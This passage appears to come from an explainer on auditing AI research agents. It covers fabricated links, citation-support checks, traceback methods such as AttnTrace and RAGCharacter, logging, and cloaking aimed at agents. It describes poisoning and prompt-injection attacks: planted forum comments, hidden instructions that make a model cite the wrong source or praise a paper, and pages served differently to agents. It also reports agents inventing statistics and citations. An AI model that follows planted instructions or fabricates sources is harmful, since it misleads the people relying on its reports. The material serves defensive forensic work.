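| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links pointed to real pages that had gone offline. All these products date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates a lower bound, but they also count a real page as fabricated if the archive never saved it, so the rates could be too high.

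The free tool urlhealth, released with the study, automates this check. When three models used it to correct their own links before answering, the share of dead links fell 6- to 79-fold. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

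None of this helps against a planted forum comment, because the forum is real.

### Does the source support the sentence?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, check a report claim by claim:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each with its citation. A citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it.
2. The program fetches each cited page.
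3. A language model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
4. A language model judges whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The sentence fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't contain them, or leaves the judge unsure.

One paper tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 77%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48% and 49%. The paper calls this test of support a "Fact Check", but it only compares a sentence with the cited page and can't show whether either is true.

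Citations became less accurate as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Dong and colleagues had found that extra searches reduce the influence of a planted page, so a higher limit that protects the report from manipulation may also make its citations less accurate.

These scores may be somewhat too harsh. If the judge is unsure, that counts against the agent, and the rule in step 1 can tie a page to sentences the agent never meant it to support.

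*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which also counts a sentence as wrong if it needs a citation and has none. On 20 questions, three leading open-source systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The lowest-scoring system ran on a small model that often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences from generative search engines, but the two studies' systems and methods differ too much for their results to show a trend.

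Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors to their source. They compared each faulty sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it. If the error was already in that material, they moved back to the agent that had supplied it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, 84.7% of the errors began with the agent that assembles the final report. About 31% of all errors in AI-Q's reports were invented content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Telling the assembling agent not to use uncited information raised the score from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions, a gain that could be due to chance.

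### A planted comment that passes two checks

Suppose the analyst's report says, "A warehouse has run twelve Birch robots for two years without a breakdown." The report cites a forum thread where someone working for Birch, posing as a warehouse manager, posted that claim.

| Question | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The thread loads, and the archive has copies going back years | Pass |
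| Does it support the sentence? | The comment gives the same maker, number of robots, period and result | Pass |
| Is the sentence true? | The warehouse doesn't exist | Fail |

Luo and colleagues point out that checking citations confirms only that a report agrees with its sources. An agent that cited every source accurately would still repeat the planted comment. The second check may even distract the analyst from the problem. If about half of her report's 29 citations fail, she has some 15 sentences to investigate, and the planted one isn't among them.

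To answer the third question, a checker has to look beyond the report's own citation. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a language model give two separate verdicts on each claim. The first uses only the report's citation, and the second can use all the evidence the checker has gathered. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. Separating the verdicts is useful, but a search for more evidence can return more of the attacker's pages, as it did in the experiments with FORGE and agenda seeding.

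*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no benchmark that audits the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability.

### Finding the passages behind a statement

Suppose a dealer tells the analyst that the claim about Birch can't be right. Traceback means finding which passages in the model's input caused it to write the claim. The analyst can start with the citation, but the model may have relied on one page and cited another, and a hidden instruction can make it cite the wrong source.

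An investigator could remove one passage at a time and see whether the model still makes a suspicious claim. This fails if the attacker planted two passages, because either one is enough to produce the claim when the other is gone. Testing every combination would solve this but would take far too long with dozens of passages.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention weights instead. As a model writes each token, it calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, and these weights offer a clue to which passages influenced the statement. The method takes the user's instruction, the retrieved passages and the suspect output, and works like this:

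1. It runs all three through a language model and records the average weight that the output gives to each token in the passages.
2. It scores each passage by averaging only its K highest-weighted tokens. Much of the weight falls on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the other weights are mostly noise.
3. It repeats this with B random subsets of the passages and averages the scores.
4. It returns the passages with the highest scores, five by default.

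The final score of passage t is:

α(t) = (1/B) × Σ_b e(b, t)

Here e(b, t) is the passage's score in subset b, or zero if that subset leaves the passage out.

Step 3 deals with planted passages that repeat each other. If one planted passage alone would receive a weight of 0.6, two might receive 0.3 each, and ten only 0.06 each, which makes them hard to tell apart from genuine passages. A random subset usually contains fewer of them, so each receives a larger weight and is easier to detect.

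On HotpotQA, 95% of the passages that AttnTrace returned were planted, and it found 95% of the planted passages. TracLLM, an earlier method that removes passages and reruns the model, scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor, while TracLLM took more than 100 seconds. Wang and colleagues also report that AttnTrace withstood an attack designed to evade it, and that it could find the hidden instruction that led an AI to review a scientific paper favourably.

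The standard test suited the method because the researchers planted five texts per question and had the method return five passages. A real investigator doesn't know how many texts were planted. If there was only one, at least four of the five returned passages are not planted texts.

AttnTrace needs access to a model's internal weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. The investigator can use an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B instead, but this shows which passages influence the substitute, and the original model may have relied on different passages.

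### Finding the planted words inside a passage

If a forum thread contains 1,000 honest words and 13 planted ones, an operator who deletes the whole thread from a knowledge base also loses the honest comments. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes this as a weakness of RAGForensics, an earlier traceback method that returns a ranked list of suspicious passages but doesn't identify the planted words within them.

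The RAGCharacter method has two stages. In the first, the system runs as usual and keeps a log. The second begins if someone reports a bad answer. The method takes the logged question, answer and passages and picks out suspicious stretches of text. It then hides one stretch at a time, keeping the surrounding text, and asks the model the question again. If the bad answer disappears, it probably depended on the hidden words.

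This method needs only query access to the model, so it also works with closed commercial models. Each attempt requires another model call, so the method limits the number of attempts. Cui and Liu tested it on two sets of questions with five kinds of poisoning attack and six language models. They report that it had the best overall balance between finding the planted words and not flagging harmless ones, though on a benchmark they designed themselves. Answers vary between runs even without an attack, so an investigator should repeat each test several times.

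### Following a claim through several rounds

Both methods trace one output back to one set of passages. Wang and colleagues describe question-answering and meeting-summary tasks, and Cui and Liu describe question-answering tasks, so neither set of experiments shows how well traceback works on a report built over several rounds.

In such a report, the model that writes the final text may see only notes. Traceback would connect the sentence to a note, and the investigator would have to run it again to trace the note to a page, with each extra step adding a chance of picking the wrong text.

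A hijacked search is even harder to trace. Suppose a planted page makes the agent research leasing, and the agent then finds a legitimate article about leasing prices. Tracing a price back to its source leads to the legitimate article. To find the planted page, the investigator has to ask why the agent searched for leasing at all.

Hirsch and colleagues traced claims back through reports of this kind, but they were looking for ordinary mistakes. Their method assumes that the original pages are reliable, so if every agent had copied and cited a planted comment correctly, the method would trace the claim to the forum thread and find no agent at fault.

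### What the operator has to record

All these investigations depend on records that the system makes while it works.

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Every search query, and what the agent had read before it | Whether a planted page changed the direction of the research |
| Each page and snippet as the agent received it | What the source contained at the time |
| The exact passages in each prompt | Which parts of a long page reached the model |
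| Notes and drafts | Where a claim first appeared or changed |
| The link from each claim to its source passage | Where to start looking |

Finding manipulation afterwards requires copies of the pages the agent read, not just their addresses, because an attacker can delete the comment once the agent has read it. Honest pages also change, and two programs that fetch the same page may get different text. Hirsch and colleagues therefore checked citations against the copies in the system's log instead of downloading the pages again. They could also spot fabricated addresses, because the log contained only addresses the agent had retrieved.

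Links between claims and sources can break inside the system. MS-Agent, another system Hirsch and colleagues studied, sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the original document.

To replay an answer, the operator should also record the model version and settings. The log will contain private material, including the analyst's purchase memo, so it needs at least the same access restrictions as the files. If the analyst uses a hosted agent, the vendor controls most of these records, and she may have only the report and its citations.

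### Pages that look different to people

A website can recognise an agent's requests and send the agent a different page from the one people see. This trick, called cloaking, is an old way to deceive search engines. A robot maker could show agents a page describing its robots as the most reliable on the market, and show everyone else an ordinary product page. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed examined cloaking aimed at research agents.

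Cloaking can mislead a citation checker in two ways. If the checker fetches the page as the agent did, it receives the false version and passes the sentence. If it uses an ordinary browser, it receives the harmless version and fails the sentence, which then looks like one of the many claims that models attribute to the wrong source. Luo and colleagues note that when a link doesn't open, a reader similarly can't tell whether the agent invented it, the owner deleted the page, or the site showed the agent something else.

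One suggested check is to fetch the cited pages again from an independent location and compare the results. This is much more useful with the agent's saved copy, which shows what the agent actually read. But many legitimate pages differ between visits because of news updates, price changes or the visitor's country, so a difference is only a reason to investigate further.

### Someone has to suspect the report first

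Traceback starts with a statement already flagged as doubtful. Wang and colleagues expect a developer's tests, a user's complaint, a fact-checking system or an attack detector to flag it. In many cases none of these will do so, since WARP's poisoned reports closely resembled clean ones.

The analyst could trace all 29 claims, not just those she doubts, in about five minutes at 10 seconds each. But true claims also come from passages, so she would get a list of influential passages for every claim, and nothing in the lists would show which passages an attacker had written.
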